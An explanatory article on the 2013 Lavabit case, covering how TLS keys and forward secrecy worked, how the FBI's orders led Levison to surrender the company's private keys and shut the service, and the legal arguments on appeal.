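# The Lavabit case and the compelled surrender of a provider's master encryption keys

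## What did Lavabit's private keys protect?

The Lavabit case was a legal dispute between the United States government and Lavabit, a small email provider in Texas, over the company's encryption keys. In the summer of 2013, the FBI wanted data about one Lavabit user and obtained court orders for the private keys that protected every user's connections. Ladar Levison, who owned and ran the company, resisted, gave up the keys after a judge held him in contempt, and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 but did not decide whether a government may demand keys that protect all users' data to get the data of one. That question also matters to companies that encrypt the weights of their AI models (the learned numbers that make up a model).

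Much of the argument turns on what the keys could open, so the engineering comes first.

Lavabit started in the summer of 2004 under the name Nerdshack. Levison (2009) counted about 140,000 registered users and 12,000 logins a day in *In Memoriam*, a description of the system that the website High Scalability reposted when the service closed. By 2013 the company had more than 400,000 users, according to Judge Agee's (2014) appeals court opinion in the case, *In Re*.

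Lavabit competed with Gmail and Yahoo on privacy, and it used two kinds of encryption. Transport encryption protected traffic between users and Lavabit's servers. Like nearly everyone else, Lavabit used TLS for this (called by its older name, SSL, in the court papers). Storage encryption, which few providers offered, protected mail stored on the servers.

Every user got TLS, but only paying customers got storage encryption. In 2009 Lavabit had about 1,500 paying customers, roughly 1% of its registered users. The share may have been higher by 2013, but the briefs on Lavabit's side are unclear about who had which kind of encryption. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2013) told the appeals court in a supporting brief that the company encrypted "each user's stored email messages". Lavabit's *Brief of Appellant* (2013) describes both kinds of encryption as protection for paying customers,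 shortly after saying that Lavabit had 400,000 users. Most of those users probably had only TLS.

### Keys, certificates and the handshake

TLS encrypts traffic between a user's device and a server and lets the device check that it has reached the right server. Both functions depend on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The server gives its public key to anyone who connects and keeps its private key secret. Only the private key can decrypt what the public key has encrypted. Agee compares this to a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only the key-holder can open.

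A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. So a certificate authority, a company that browsers and mail programs trust for this purpose, signs a certificate tying the key to a name such as lavabit.com. GoDaddy was Lavabit's certificate authority and revoked the certificate once the surrender of the keys became public.

A connection begins with an exchange called the handshake. Agee outlines it in a footnote. In the form that was most common in 2013, which uses a method called RSA key exchange, it goes like this:

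1. The user's program, called the client, sends a "hello" with a list of the encryption methods it supports and a fresh random number.
2. The server replies with its choice of method and a random number of its own.
3. The server sends its certificate, which contains its public key.
4. The client checks the authority's signature, the name on the certificate and the expiry date.
5. The client invents a secret value (the "pre-master secret"), encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it.
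6. The server decrypts the value with its private key. An impostor without the private key gets stuck here.
7. Both sides mix the secret value with the two random numbers and derive a "master secret", and from that the session keys.
8. Each side sends a closing message under the new keys, to confirm that nobody tampered with the exchange.

The session keys then encrypt everything sent, including the username, password and messages. The "master secret" in step 7 belongs to a single session and is different from the "master keys" that Lavabit surrendered. Lavabit's lawyers used "master keys" to mean the private keys, because anyone holding them could listen in on the company's communications with any customer.

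### Why a recording matters

In RSA key exchange, the secret that unlocks the session crosses the network, encrypted, in step 5. An eavesdropper can store it and wait.

An example with very small numbers shows the problem. Suppose the server multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get n = 33. Its public key is n together with the exponent e = 3, and its private key is the exponent d = 7. (This works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.) The client chooses the secret 4. It computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The server computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, so both now have the secret.

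The eavesdropper's recording contains 33, 3, 31 and the two random numbers, all of which crossed the network unencrypted. With real keys, the recording is useless without d, because n is hundreds of digits long, too long for anyone to find its primes. But an eavesdropper who gets d a year later can repeat the server's calculation, recover the 4, derive the session keys and read the session. The same d works on every other session in the archive.

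Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange avoids this. The client and server publicly agree on a prime p = 23 and a base g = 5. The client picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. The client then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is never sent over the network. When the session ends, both sides delete their secret numbers and the session keys.

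The server still uses its long-term private key, but now to sign its 19 so that the client knows where the number came from. A recording of this session contains 23, 5, 8, 19 and the signature, and the private key doesn't help anyone find 6 or 15. (Anyone could find them by trial here because the numbers are so small, but nobody can with numbers of realistic size.) A private key obtained later therefore cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier, a property called forward secrecy.

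The danger was publicly known at the time. In June 2013, the month the FBI first went to Lavabit, the TLS specialist Ivan Ristic (2013) explained that someone who stored traffic encrypted using RSA key exchange could decrypt all of it once they had the server's key, and that a warrant was one way to get the key.

### What the holder of a key could do

According to Agee, an outsider with a private key might read traffic tied to that key as it passes, decrypt past traffic in some circumstances, and impersonate the server. With RSA key exchange, all three are possible, and reading the traffic requires only a passive tap on the line. With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, the key cannot decrypt traffic from a passive tap, whether live or recorded, but the outsider can still impersonate the server and read live traffic that way.

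Suppose an intruder who has the private key sits between the client and server of the last example. The intruder picks the secret number 3, works out that 5³ leaves a remainder of 10, and sends the client 10 instead of the server's 19, with a valid signature. The client raises 10 to the power 6 and gets 6. The intruder raises the client's 8 to the power 3 and also gets 6. The intruder also sends 10 to the real server as if from the client, and by the same method the intruder and server both get 5. Every message from the client then reaches the intruder under keys derived from 6. The intruder reads it, re-encrypts it under keys derived from 5 and passes it along. Engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this attack, because it only protects sessions that are already over.

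According to Lavabit's brief, the company also used the same keys to sign messages and software, a use missing from Agee's list. Anyone who held the keys could presumably have passed off a forged program as Lavabit's own.

### Did Lavabit have forward secrecy in 2013?

Most connections to Lavabit probably did not use perfect forward secrecy (PFS). The best evidence is a remark from later that year by the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, who wrote in *A critique of Lavabit* that the company "wasn't preferring PFS SSL cipher suites". A cipher suite is one of the bundles of methods from which the server chooses in step 2. Marlinspike concluded that the government could have used Lavabit's key to decrypt earlier traffic.

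"Wasn't preferring" is weaker than "didn't support", so some clients may have negotiated forward secrecy anyway. Marlinspike does not explain the basis for the claim, and Agee leaves the matter open, noting only that some available technologies can prevent the decryption of past traffic. But the claim fits what was normal then. Network Computing's *Many SSL Connections Missing Added Protection, Netcraft Says* reported that, according to an analysis by the internet-services company Netcraft, the vast majority of TLS traffic did not use forward secrecy.

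Marlinspike used the point to suggest why the FBI demanded Lavabit's own keys. If the government had only wanted to impersonate Lavabit from then on, it might have persuaded a certificate authority to issue a certificate in Lavabit's name for a key the government held. But only Lavabit's real keys could decrypt old recordings, so perhaps the government wanted past email. Marlinspike offered this as a guess, alongside the possibility that the officials were lazy and expected no resistance. Another possible explanation is that the FBI needed the keys to carry out a court order to collect data about one account in real time. The collection device it installed on Lavabit's system could not pick out that account's data from the encrypted stream. With RSA key exchange, the private keys would have let the FBI do so without impersonating Lavabit.

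An order for the same keys would yield less today. TLS 1.3, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2018, removed RSA key exchange. The key in a server's certificate now serves only for signing, and every handshake that relies on a certificate uses fresh Diffie-Hellman secrets. If a provider that ran only TLS 1.3 surrendered its certificate keys, the recipient could impersonate the provider but could not use the keys to decrypt recorded traffic. Many servers still accept older versions from older clients, and those sessions may lack this protection, known as forward secrecy. Forward secrecy also depends on the underlying mathematics holding up. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use,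 but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

### Five key pairs for 400,000 people

Lavabit had five key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported. A mail protocol is the set of rules a mail program and a server use to exchange messages. POP and IMAP are for fetching mail, and SMTP is for sending it. Every customer who fetched mail by POP therefore relied on the same private key. According to Levison's 2009 figures, 80 percent of daily logins used POP, so if the company already had one key pair per protocol, a single private key protected all of those logins.

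Agee attributes the sharing to "technological and financial reasons" and adds that some other providers did the same. The technological reason is the order of the handshake. The server has to present a certificate in step 3, but the user's name and password arrive only after step 8, so the server can't choose a key based on the username. Lavabit could have given each customer a separate server address with its own certificate, but that would have meant buying and managing several hundred thousand certificates.

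Lavabit had no separate TLS key for the target. As the ACLU pointed out, the FBI's chosen method could not isolate one user's data without intercepting and scanning everyone else's. Levison told the trial judge that the keys would also expose his own administrative traffic.

### The password at login

Paying customers also had storage encryption, but because of its design, it may not have kept their old mail safe after Lavabit lost control of its TLS keys.

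When a customer turned the feature on, Lavabit's server generated a key pair for that customer alone, separate from the five TLS pairs. According to the company's description, which a user called Peufelon (2011) copied into a LinuxQuestions forum discussion, these were 521-bit elliptic-curve keys. The server stored the public key unencrypted and encrypted the private key with AES, a standard cipher, under a key made from a hash (a one-way scrambling) of the customer's password. The server encrypted each incoming message with the customer's public key and saved it. When the customer wanted to read a message, their mail program sent the password to the server, which unlocked the private key, decrypted the message and sent it back in readable form through the TLS connection.

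All of this happened on Lavabit's machines. Peufelon noticed that an incoming message would therefore have to exist on the server in readable form before the server could encrypt it.

More importantly, TLS was the only protection in transit for customers' passwords, on which Lavabit's storage encryption depended. Some mail systems let a program prove that it has the right password without sending it. Levison explained in 2009 that Lavabit did not support this because the server needed the plain password to unlock the customer's private key. The company "decided to support SSL instead", which encrypted the password in transit along with everything else.

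Someone with the TLS private key who intercepted a customer's login, or decrypted a recording of one, would have had that customer's password. They could then have logged in as the customer or, with a copy of Lavabit's encrypted files, unlocked the customer's private key and read the stored mail. In this sense the TLS keys were master keys to both kinds of encryption, although they gave access to stored mail only for customers whose logins somebody had captured.

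In *Lavabit's and Snowden's Solos*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Levison (2016) described the case as "a MitM attack to capture the password during login". He added that a warrant had also demanded the encrypted user data and encrypted user keys, which were largely worthless without the password. Levison fought the orders, so this is one side's view. The government said it wanted one user's metadata, such as senders, recipients and times.

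### Could Lavabit read its users' mail?

Lavabit's front page in July 2013 advertised a service "so secure that even our administrators can't read your e-mail". Marlinspike's main criticism was that this was untrue. An ordinary email provider, Marlinspike wrote, has to worry about three adversaries, and Lavabit's design was vulnerable to all of them. The server's operator could start keeping passwords at any time, someone who broke into the server could log them as they arrived, and someone who intercepted the connection could capture them in transit. Customers couldn't check whether the server was encrypting anything. Marlinspike called the product snake oil and said its cryptography amounted to "a lot of overhead and some shorthand for a promise not to peek". Marlinspike still praised Levison's stand against the government as courageous and thought it deserved support in court.

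Marlinspike was right about the operator, and the best evidence comes from Levison. According to Agee, Levison indicated to the FBI at their first meeting that he could decrypt the target's information but would not, because Lavabit did not want to "defeat [its] own system". Even the ACLU, arguing on Lavabit's side, acknowledged that the servers briefly held passwords, private keys and readable mail before wiping them from memory. *A Court Order is an Insider Attack*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a provider under a court order is in the same position as one with a rogue employee, and that Lavabit's trouble came from having too little protection against insiders. If Lavabit had built its systems so that nobody could extract the master key, it could not have complied with the order, and a corrupt employee could not have sold the key.

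But Marlinspike went too far in treating Lavabit as no better than an ordinary provider. The three adversaries don't include a thief or an agency that copies the disks but has no access to live logins. Storage encryption was useful against that kind of attacker, as Levison's 2016 remark about worthless data suggests. An ordinary provider's disks would normally have been enough for such an attacker to read the email.

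Levison had disclosed the mechanism. The 2009 account says plainly that the server needed the password, and Marlinspike took his description of the design from one of Levison's blog posts. But the slogan was misleading, because a customer who read only the front page would have had no reason to suspect that the privacy of stored mail depended on the company's good conduct and on five private keys.

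Levison brought back part of the old design when he reopened Lavabit in 2017. The Intercept's *Encrypted email service once used by Edward Snowden to relaunch* (2017) reported that customers would be able to choose between modes called Trustful, Cautious and Paranoid. Trustful, the easiest to use, still encrypted mail on Lavabit's server. Its users still had to trust the company not to obtain their passwords, although Levison had now published the server's code so that outsiders could check the design. Lavabit also installed a hardware security module, a device that can use a key without releasing it, as a stopgap until it could offer end-to-end encryption, in which the user's own device encrypts the mail and the TLS keys matter much less.

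## How did an order about one user end with Lavabit surrendering its keys and closing?

The government began by asking Lavabit for one customer's billing details, and two months later it had the private keys to every user's connections. The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, later unsealed most of its file on the case. The file, *Redacted Pleadings Exhibits 1–23*, contains the orders, the motions and the transcripts of both hearings. It differs in several places from the appeals court's 2014 account.

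### The first requests

On June 8, 2013, the FBI served Lavabit with a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence that prosecutors issue in a grand jury's name. The subpoena sought billing and subscriber information for one account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013), its main filing in the later appeal. Lavabit's lawyers wrote that the company supplied this information, as its privacy policy allowed when the law compelled disclosure. They added that Lavabit limited its secure service to paying customers partly so that payments could be traced to anyone who used an account for a crime.

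On June 10 the government obtained a court order for everything about the account except the contents of messages: names, payment details, login times, IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), and the source and destination of every email since the account opened. Lavabit had ten days to comply. Levison received the order on June 11 and mailed a reply, which reached the government on June 27, a week after the deadline. Prosecutors complained that it contained very little of what they had asked for.

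Levison may have had little more to hand over. His lawyer later told the trial judge that most providers log who writes to whom and from which IP address, and that Lavabit had chosen not to.

If the past records didn't exist, the FBI could still collect new ones. At about 4 p.m. on June 28, Magistrate Judge Theresa Buchanan signed a pen/trap order, which authorizes real-time collection of metadata but not content. (A pen register records outgoing addressing information and a trap-and-trace device records incoming information. For email, one device often does both.) The order let the FBI record the senders, recipients and times of the target's emails, and the time and IP address of each login, for 60 days. The FBI had to take reasonable steps to avoid capturing subject lines. Lavabit had to provide "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" to install and use the device.

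FBI agents went to Levison's home in Dallas the same day. He told them he would not comply and wanted to speak to a lawyer. The agents were unsure whether he thought the job was technically impossible, too difficult, or contrary to the way he ran his business.

The government went back to Buchanan that evening and got a second order, which required Lavabit to comply at once and give the FBI "unencrypted data". Disobedience could bring any penalty within the court's power, including criminal contempt. Neither of the June 28 orders mentioned encryption keys.

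The two sides never agreed on what Levison had said at that first meeting. The government told Buchanan that Levison had admitted he could decrypt the target's information. Levison told the trial judge in July that the agent had misunderstood. He said he could not decrypt mail stored on his servers and held only the keys to traffic going in and out. That was true of the system at the time, but the agent's impression had some basis, since Levison could have started keeping passwords.

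### Eleven days

Between June 28 and July 9 the FBI tried many times to speak to Levison about the order. Agee wrote for the appeals court that Levison "ignored the FBI's repeated requests to confer". But the prosecutors' filings show that when an agent emailed Levison on July 6 to restate what the FBI wanted, he replied the same day that "we don't record this data", though he did not offer to help.

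On July 9, Judge Claude Hilton ordered Levison to appear on July 16 at the federal district court in Alexandria, Virginia, more than a thousand miles from Dallas. Levison had to "show cause", meaning explain why the court should not hold him and his company in contempt.

The order led Levison to talk with the government. The next day, he joined a conference call from the FBI's Dallas office with prosecutors, agents and his lawyer, Marcia Hofmann, who was in San Francisco. He asked how the FBI would install the device, what it would capture, and what data the government would look at and keep. The agents promised to review only the data that the order covered. They also said they would need access to his server and the encryption keys, and the government later wrote that Levison "appeared to agree" that they needed this access. He made no commitment during the call.

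On July 11, Hofmann told the government that she no longer represented Levison or Lavabit, though she was back on the legal team by the time of the appeal. Levison told prosecutors that he would not come to court unless the government paid for the trip. They responded with a grand jury subpoena, because the government pays the travel costs of grand jury witnesses.

The subpoena also required Levison to bring the public and private keys that Lavabit used in any SSL or TLS session. The June 28 orders had not explicitly named the keys. When agents knocked on Levison's door to serve the subpoena, they saw him leave by the back, get into his car and drive away. They served him later that evening. The government eventually withdrew the subpoena, but by then it had a warrant for the same keys.

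Lavabit's lawyers claimed in the appeal that the government had already demanded the keys orally, soon after the pen/trap order. This is hard to reconcile with Levison's complaint to the judge on July 16 that the June 28 orders had never come with "an explicit demand" for the keys.

### The offer of July 13

On July 13, Levison, now without a lawyer, emailed prosecutors to propose collecting the data himself. He offered to record the target's login and logout times, IP address, and email headers that carry no content, including To, Cc, From, Date and Reply-To. He would add more headers if the government named them in advance.

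Levison wanted $2,000 for development time and equipment. He would hand over the data at the end of the 60 days, or occasionally before then "as my schedule allows". For another $1,500, he would automate the process and upload the data to an FBI server every day.

Prosecutors refused the same day. They said that a pen/trap device monitors traffic in real time and that data delivered after 60 days was useless to them. They also doubted that his price counted as "reasonable expenses", the only expenses the law let them reimburse. Levison replied that he did not think the order required real-time access. He added that replacing Lavabit's TLS certificate would cost $2,000, and the prosecutors could not tell whether this was on top of the $3,500.

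The price was probably not the real obstacle. Levison's lawyer later estimated that the programming would take 20 to 40 hours, so $2,000 works out to $50 to $100 an hour, before equipment. But as Agee noted, Levison never explained the figure to the government or asked the court to approve it.

The delay was a stronger objection. In a footnote to its brief, the government explained that seeing an IP address in real time can help agents find and arrest a fugitive. A daily upload would often have been too late for that, though soon enough to learn who the target was writing to.

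The hardest problem was trust. Agee pointed out that the government could not have verified Levison's data, a concern because he seemed hostile to the investigation. The FBI could have run some checks, such as sending emails to the account and seeing whether they appeared in the log, but Levison could still have left out a particular correspondent without anyone noticing. Levison, for his part, worried that he could not verify what the FBI did with the keys once it had them.

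### The first hearing

On the morning of July 16, before the hearing, Hilton signed a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, the law that lets the government demand user data from providers. The warrant covered all information needed to decrypt the target's communications, "including encryption keys and SSL keys", and all information needed to decrypt the data stored in the account. A separate order barred Lavabit from telling anyone but a lawyer about the warrant.

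The hearing lasted 21 minutes. Levison, representing himself, began by asking the court to unseal everything except the name of the account, so that the industry and the public could see what the government was asking for. James Trump, the lead prosecutor, objected that Levison wanted to "invite industry to come in and litigate as a surrogate for him". Hilton denied the request.

Levison then said that he had always agreed to the pen/trap device and had objected only to giving up the keys. This seems to have surprised Judge Hilton, who could not remember whether his order covered the keys. The prosecutor, James Trump, argued that it did, because the device's data would be meaningless without them. He also acknowledged that prosecutors had sought the warrant "to avoid litigating this issue". Hilton decided that only the device was at issue that morning. He told Trump that he would not deal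 with "a contempt before there's any contempt", and declined to ask Levison whether he would obey a warrant that nobody had yet served.

Hilton also suggested that the government could search for the keys. James Trump replied that it couldn't, since only Levison knew and possessed them, and said, "We can't take it from him involuntarily." So although the document was called a search and seizure warrant, it depended entirely on Levison's cooperation.

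Before the hearing ended, Levison asked for an outside audit to make sure the FBI collected only what the order allowed. Hilton refused, saying the law already provided the necessary checks. He advised Levison more than once to get a lawyer, and set another hearing for July 26 to confirm that the device was in place.

Levison kept his word about the device, and the FBI installed it at Lavabit's internet service provider, where it could receive the same traffic as on Lavabit's own server. But without the keys, the device could not pick out the target's encrypted traffic. The prosecutors told Hilton that it was failing to capture data on "all of the e-mails" sent to and from the account, which could mean it captured data on some of them or none. Some is more likely, because mail between providers often travelled unencrypted in 2013.

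### The second hearing

Levison's new lawyer, Jesse Binnall, filed two motions on July 25, the day before the next scheduled hearing. One asked Hilton to quash (cancel) the subpoena and the warrant, and the other asked him to unseal the file and lift the gag order. As a fallback, Binnall asked that Lavabit be allowed to revoke the compromised key and issue a new one at the government's expense.

The government answered that Lavabit could change its keys once the surveillance was over, and that a new certificate cost about $100. It also compared the warrant to an order to unlock the front door of an apartment building so that agents can search one apartment. The owner might imagine the agents kicking down other doors, but the government argued that this would not make the order a search of the whole building.

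The August 1 hearing lasted 25 minutes. Binnall did not dispute that the government was entitled to the target's metadata. He argued that demanding the keys was an unnecessarily broad way to get it, because handing them over would make more than 400,000 other users less secure and only the government's promise would keep agents out of those accounts. He renewed the offer to write logging code for the target's account, which would take a week to a week and a half.

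Hilton said Lavabit could hardly complain that a demand for the key was too broad when it had designed a system in which one key protected everything. He added that a telephone company could hand over call records without revealing what anyone had said, and that Lavabit could have built something similar. He saw the logging proposal as a choice about whom to trust: "And you won't trust the government. So why would the government trust you?"

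Binnall answered that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, exists to restrain the government rather than the citizen. Hilton doubted that the amendment gave the person under investigation more leeway than the government.

James Trump then said that the device would filter the whole stream of metadata and give the government only what the order covered. He said nobody would look at or store anything about the other 400,000 users. Hilton found this reasonable, denied both motions, and ordered Levison to produce the keys. Binnall asked for five days, but Hilton gave him about 24 hours, until 5 p.m. Dallas time on August 2.

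### The printout

At about 1:30 p.m. on August 2, Levison gave the FBI the keys as an 11-page printout in what looked like 4-point type, about a third the size of ordinary print. Most of it was illegible. The agents in Dallas said the original was slightly clearer than the scan in the court file but that they still could not read it. Motherboard reported on the pages after the court unsealed them as an exhibit.

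The government counted five keys of 512 characters each. The FBI would have had to type in all 2,560 characters, and a single mistake would have stopped the device from decrypting anything. The count is probably too low, and the typing job was probably even larger, because 2,560 characters in 4-point type would fit easily on one page.

Although Hilton's order did not specify a format and Levison met the deadline with three and a half hours to spare, it's hard to see the printout as an honest attempt to comply. A TLS key is a small file, and printing one in tiny type takes more effort than copying it to a disc.

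An hour later a prosecutor told Binnall that the government needed the keys in electronic form. Binnall replied that evening that Levison "thinks" he could have them ready by Monday, August 5. On Sunday the government set a deadline of 10 a.m. Dallas time on Monday and asked for the keys in PEM format (a standard file format for TLS keys) on a hand-delivered CD.

Lavabit had not provided the CD by Monday morning. According to Agee, Lavabit did not respond to the government's instructions, but the government's motion for sanctions describes a conversation that morning in which Binnall said Levison might be able to provide it by 5 p.m. The prosecutor told him this was unacceptable for a job that should take five to ten minutes.

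The government asked Hilton for a fine of $5,000 a day until Levison complied, up from the $1,000 it had suggested in July. Hilton granted the request the same day, holding Levison and Lavabit in civil contempt, in which the penalty stops when the party obeys. Levison also missed the 5 p.m. time his lawyer had suggested. At about 11 a.m. on Wednesday, August 7, he left a disc with working keys at the FBI's Dallas office.

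### Did anyone pay the fine?

Fortune (2016) summed up the end of the standoff as "Two days and $10,000 later". The government had asked for the fine to start at noon Eastern time on August 5, and the penalty ran until 11 a.m. in Dallas (noon Eastern) on August 7, almost exactly 48 hours.

But that is the amount that accrued, and there is no public sign that anyone paid it. In November 2013 the government described liability for the fine as the only practical issue left in the appeal. In April 2014, Agee wrote that Lavabit and Levison "still face potential assessments", which suggests that nobody had collected the money by then. It is unclear whether the government tried to collect it later.

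### Who was being unreasonable?

According to the government, Levison refused to comply on the first day, avoided the FBI for eleven days, slipped out of his back door, asked to be paid, and finally handed over 11 pages of largely illegible print. Metadata that isn't recorded in real time can't be recovered, so the investigation lost a day of evidence with each day of delay. Agee accepted this account and concluded that the government had lost six weeks of data on the target.

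Levison says he was always willing to help with one user and refused only to expose the rest. He answered the first subpoena, let the FBI install its device, and twice offered to collect the metadata himself. His lawyers compared the demand for Lavabit's keys to making a hotel hand over a master key to all its rooms. They called his offer a compromise that went further than the law required and caused Lavabit "profound discomfort".

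Levison's claim that he had "always agreed" to the device is hard to believe. He told the agents on June 28 that he wouldn't comply, and he made no commitment on the July 10 call either. He told Hilton that the FBI had only needed to make an appointment, but the FBI had spent much of early July trying to reach him.

But Levison did not cause all of the delay. Forty days passed between the pen/trap order and the surrender of the keys. He was clearly responsible for about 16 of them, the eleven before the show-cause order and the five between the printout and the disc. Most of the rest was ordinary court time, including ten days that Hilton allowed for installing the device. The court added another six days by moving the July 26 hearing to August 1. The prosecutors explained in their July 31 filing that they had needed time to answer Binnall's last-minute motions, though Agee later wrote that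 nothing in the record explained the move.

The government also lost by turning down the offer. If it had accepted on July 13, and the code had taken as long as Binnall estimated, Levison could have been logging the target's metadata by about July 24. Instead, the government got the keys on August 7, and Levison closed the service the same day. The government had at most a few hours of live traffic to use them on.

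The prosecutors could not have known that he would do this, and they had reason to doubt him. Still, they don't seem to have made any counter-proposal, such as having an agent supervise the logging. According to IAPP's *Lavabit founder fights contempt of court charges*, a news summary from an association of privacy professionals, one of the appeals judges criticized the FBI agents at the hearing for not working with Lavabit to get past the technical obstacles.

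### Closing the service

Levison replaced Lavabit's website with a short public letter. He wrote that he had to choose between becoming "complicit in crimes against the American people" and walking away from nearly ten years of work. He said he wished he could explain what had happened but legally could not. He advised people not to trust their private data to any company with physical ties to the United States until Congress acted or the courts set a strong precedent.

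The letter was vague because the orders barred Levison from telling anyone but his lawyers about the surveillance, the warrant or the investigation. At the August 1 hearing, Binnall had asked whether Levison could talk to members of Congress about changing the law, without naming the target, but Hilton said no.

According to Lavabit's lawyers, the gag also meant the company could not warn its customers, its business partners or the authority that had issued its certificate. A company that suspects someone else has its private keys is normally supposed to tell all of them. If Levison had stayed open, he would have had to keep selling a service as secure when he knew the FBI could read it. Closing was a way to warn users without telling them the reason.

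The closure also warned the target, as the government complained in its brief. That August, NBC News reported that Levison feared arrest for shutting down. An unnamed source told NBC that James Trump had emailed Levison's lawyer on the day of the closure to say that Levison might have violated the court's order. But by the time of the appeal hearing, the government had no plans to prosecute Levison for obstruction of justice over the closure, according to IAPP.

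Silent Circle, which sold encrypted calls and messages, shut down its own email service within about a day of Lavabit's closure. It said that no government had yet demanded anything from it and that it wanted to act before one did.

### What closing protected

Closing Lavabit protected users' future mail and passwords, because none would reach the service under keys that the FBI also held. Levison no longer had to rely on the FBI's promise to look at only one account.

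Closing Lavabit did not protect traffic that someone had already recorded. Lavabit's lawyers told the appeals court that the government could still use the keys on data it had already intercepted, including usernames, passwords and the contents of emails. If the FBI's device stored only the filtered results, as James Trump told Hilton, it left no archive to decrypt. An agency that had been saving Lavabit's traffic for other reasons could have had years of it, but there's no public evidence that any agency did this.

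The keys could also be used to impersonate Lavabit, because its certificate remained valid. Mail programs check for new messages automatically, and many would have kept trying to log in after the servers shut down. Someone who held the keys and could redirect a user's connection could have answered in Lavabit's place and collected the password. Again, there is no evidence that anyone tried this, but it was possible for two months, until GoDaddy revoked the certificate in October. Industry policy required GoDaddy to revoke it once it learned of the surrender, and it might have done so in August if Levison had been free to tell it.

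The shutdown protected users, but they lost their email accounts without notice. In October 2013, Levison briefly brought the system back with a new key so that they could change their passwords and download their stored mail.

### How the target's name came out

On October 2, 2013, the district court granted the government's request to unseal part of the record, according to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice. Two days later, PR Newswire's *Majority of Lavabit records now public* (2013) announced that 23 orders, pleadings and other documents were available, most of them redacted.

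The court had blacked out the target's name but not the laws the target was suspected of breaking. The pen/trap order cited the statutes on theft of government property, disclosing national defense information and disclosing classified communications intelligence. As HuffPost noted, the customer was accused of violating the Espionage Act, as was Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor who had leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programs that June. Many people already believed that Snowden used Lavabit.

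The government accidentally confirmed the user's identity in March 2016, when it released another batch of documents and failed to black out an email address in one of them. Wired reported that the address was Ed_snowden@lavabit.com.

This casts some doubt on the government's argument about finding fugitives. By June 28, when Buchanan signed the pen/trap order, it was public knowledge that Snowden was at a Moscow airport. His IP address might have become useful if he had moved on, but the list of people he was writing to was probably more valuable at that point, and Levison had offered to collect that.

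Levison reopened Lavabit in January 2017 with a new hardware security module meant to prevent him from handing over the TLS key if the government asked again.

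## Did the law allow the government to demand the keys?

Prosecutors demanded Lavabit's keys by three legal routes: a pen/trap order, a Stored Communications Act (SCA) warrant and a grand jury subpoena. If any of them was valid, Lavabit had to hand over the keys. On the day the company filed its appeal, Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in computer searches, wrote in *Lavabit Challenges Contempt Order in the Fourth Circuit* that Lavabit needed to show that all three were improper, and "I don't think they can do this."

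Lavabit argued that no statute covered encryption keys, and that the Constitution would have forbidden the demand even if one had. The government's case was strongest under the pen/trap statute and much weaker under the SCA warrant. The hardest question is whether the government could insist on the keys when Lavabit could collect the target's metadata itself. After the appeals court's ruling, the legal website Just Security wrote that it was still unclear "whether and when the government can compel key disclosure".

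### The duty to help with a pen/trap device

A pen/trap order covers two devices, and the statute has a separate rule for each.

| | Pen register, § 3124(a) | Trap-and-trace device, § 3124(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects from an email account | Who the user writes to | Who writes to the user, and the IP addresses the user logs in from |
| Who installs it | The government, with the provider's help | The provider, if the government asks |
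| What help the provider owes | "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary to accomplish the installation" | "all additional information, facilities and technical assistance including installation and operation" |
| How | "unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference" with the target's service | The same |

Lavabit read "installation" narrowly. Its lawyers wrote that a provider might have to tell agents which cables carry the relevant traffic, but that decrypting the traffic is part of using the device rather than installing it. They pointed out that the FBI had installed its device before it had the keys.

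The lawyers also told the court that § 3124(b) set "an identical standard" to § 3124(a). This was a bad mistake, because § 3124(b) covers operation too. The U.S. Department of Justice called the wording "fatal" to Lavabit's argument.

The difference between the two rules, including the word that hurt Lavabit most, comes from the telephone system of 1986, when Congress passed the statute. Police could run a pen register with limited help from the telephone company, but tracing an incoming call required a company technician to program the exchange's computer. In 2001 Congress extended the definitions of both devices to the internet but did not change the rules on assistance.

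Under § 3124(a), the government argued that no pen register had been installed without the keys, because the statute defines a pen register as something that "records or decodes" addressing information, and a device that couldn't decode Lavabit's traffic didn't qualify. It also quoted a dictionary that defines "install" as to set something in position "and connect or adjust for use". The government said Lavabit's reading would let a landlord point agents to a telephone wire and then refuse to unlock the closet.

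The first of these arguments is unconvincing, since a device that only records also meets the definition. The landlord example doesn't work either, because agents have to get into the closet to install the device. The dictionary helps the government more, but § 3124(a) alone would have been a close call. Section 3124(b) clearly supports the government on this point. Lavabit needed to win under both subsections because the same five keys protected incoming and outgoing mail, so a duty to surrender them for either device would have been enough.

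Lavabit also argued that surrendering the keys was neither "unobtrusive" nor a "minimum of interference", because it destroyed the reason people used the service. It cited *The Company v. United States* (2003), in which a federal appeals court refused to make a company disrupt its emergency communication service so that the government could eavesdrop. But the statute protects the service the provider gives the target. The target's email would have kept working, with only the loss of privacy that every wiretap causes. The clause does not mention the other 400,000 users. The government read the clause as a way to avoid tipping off suspects, which seems right.

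Lavabit's best argument about the statute was that Congress would not have used a clause about technical assistance to grant the power to take a key to everyone's traffic. The Supreme Court has said that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make major changes through minor provisions. Lavabit compared the demand to making the city of Richmond give the police a key to every house. Its lawyers added that if the wording was in doubt, the court should choose the reading that avoided a constitutional problem.

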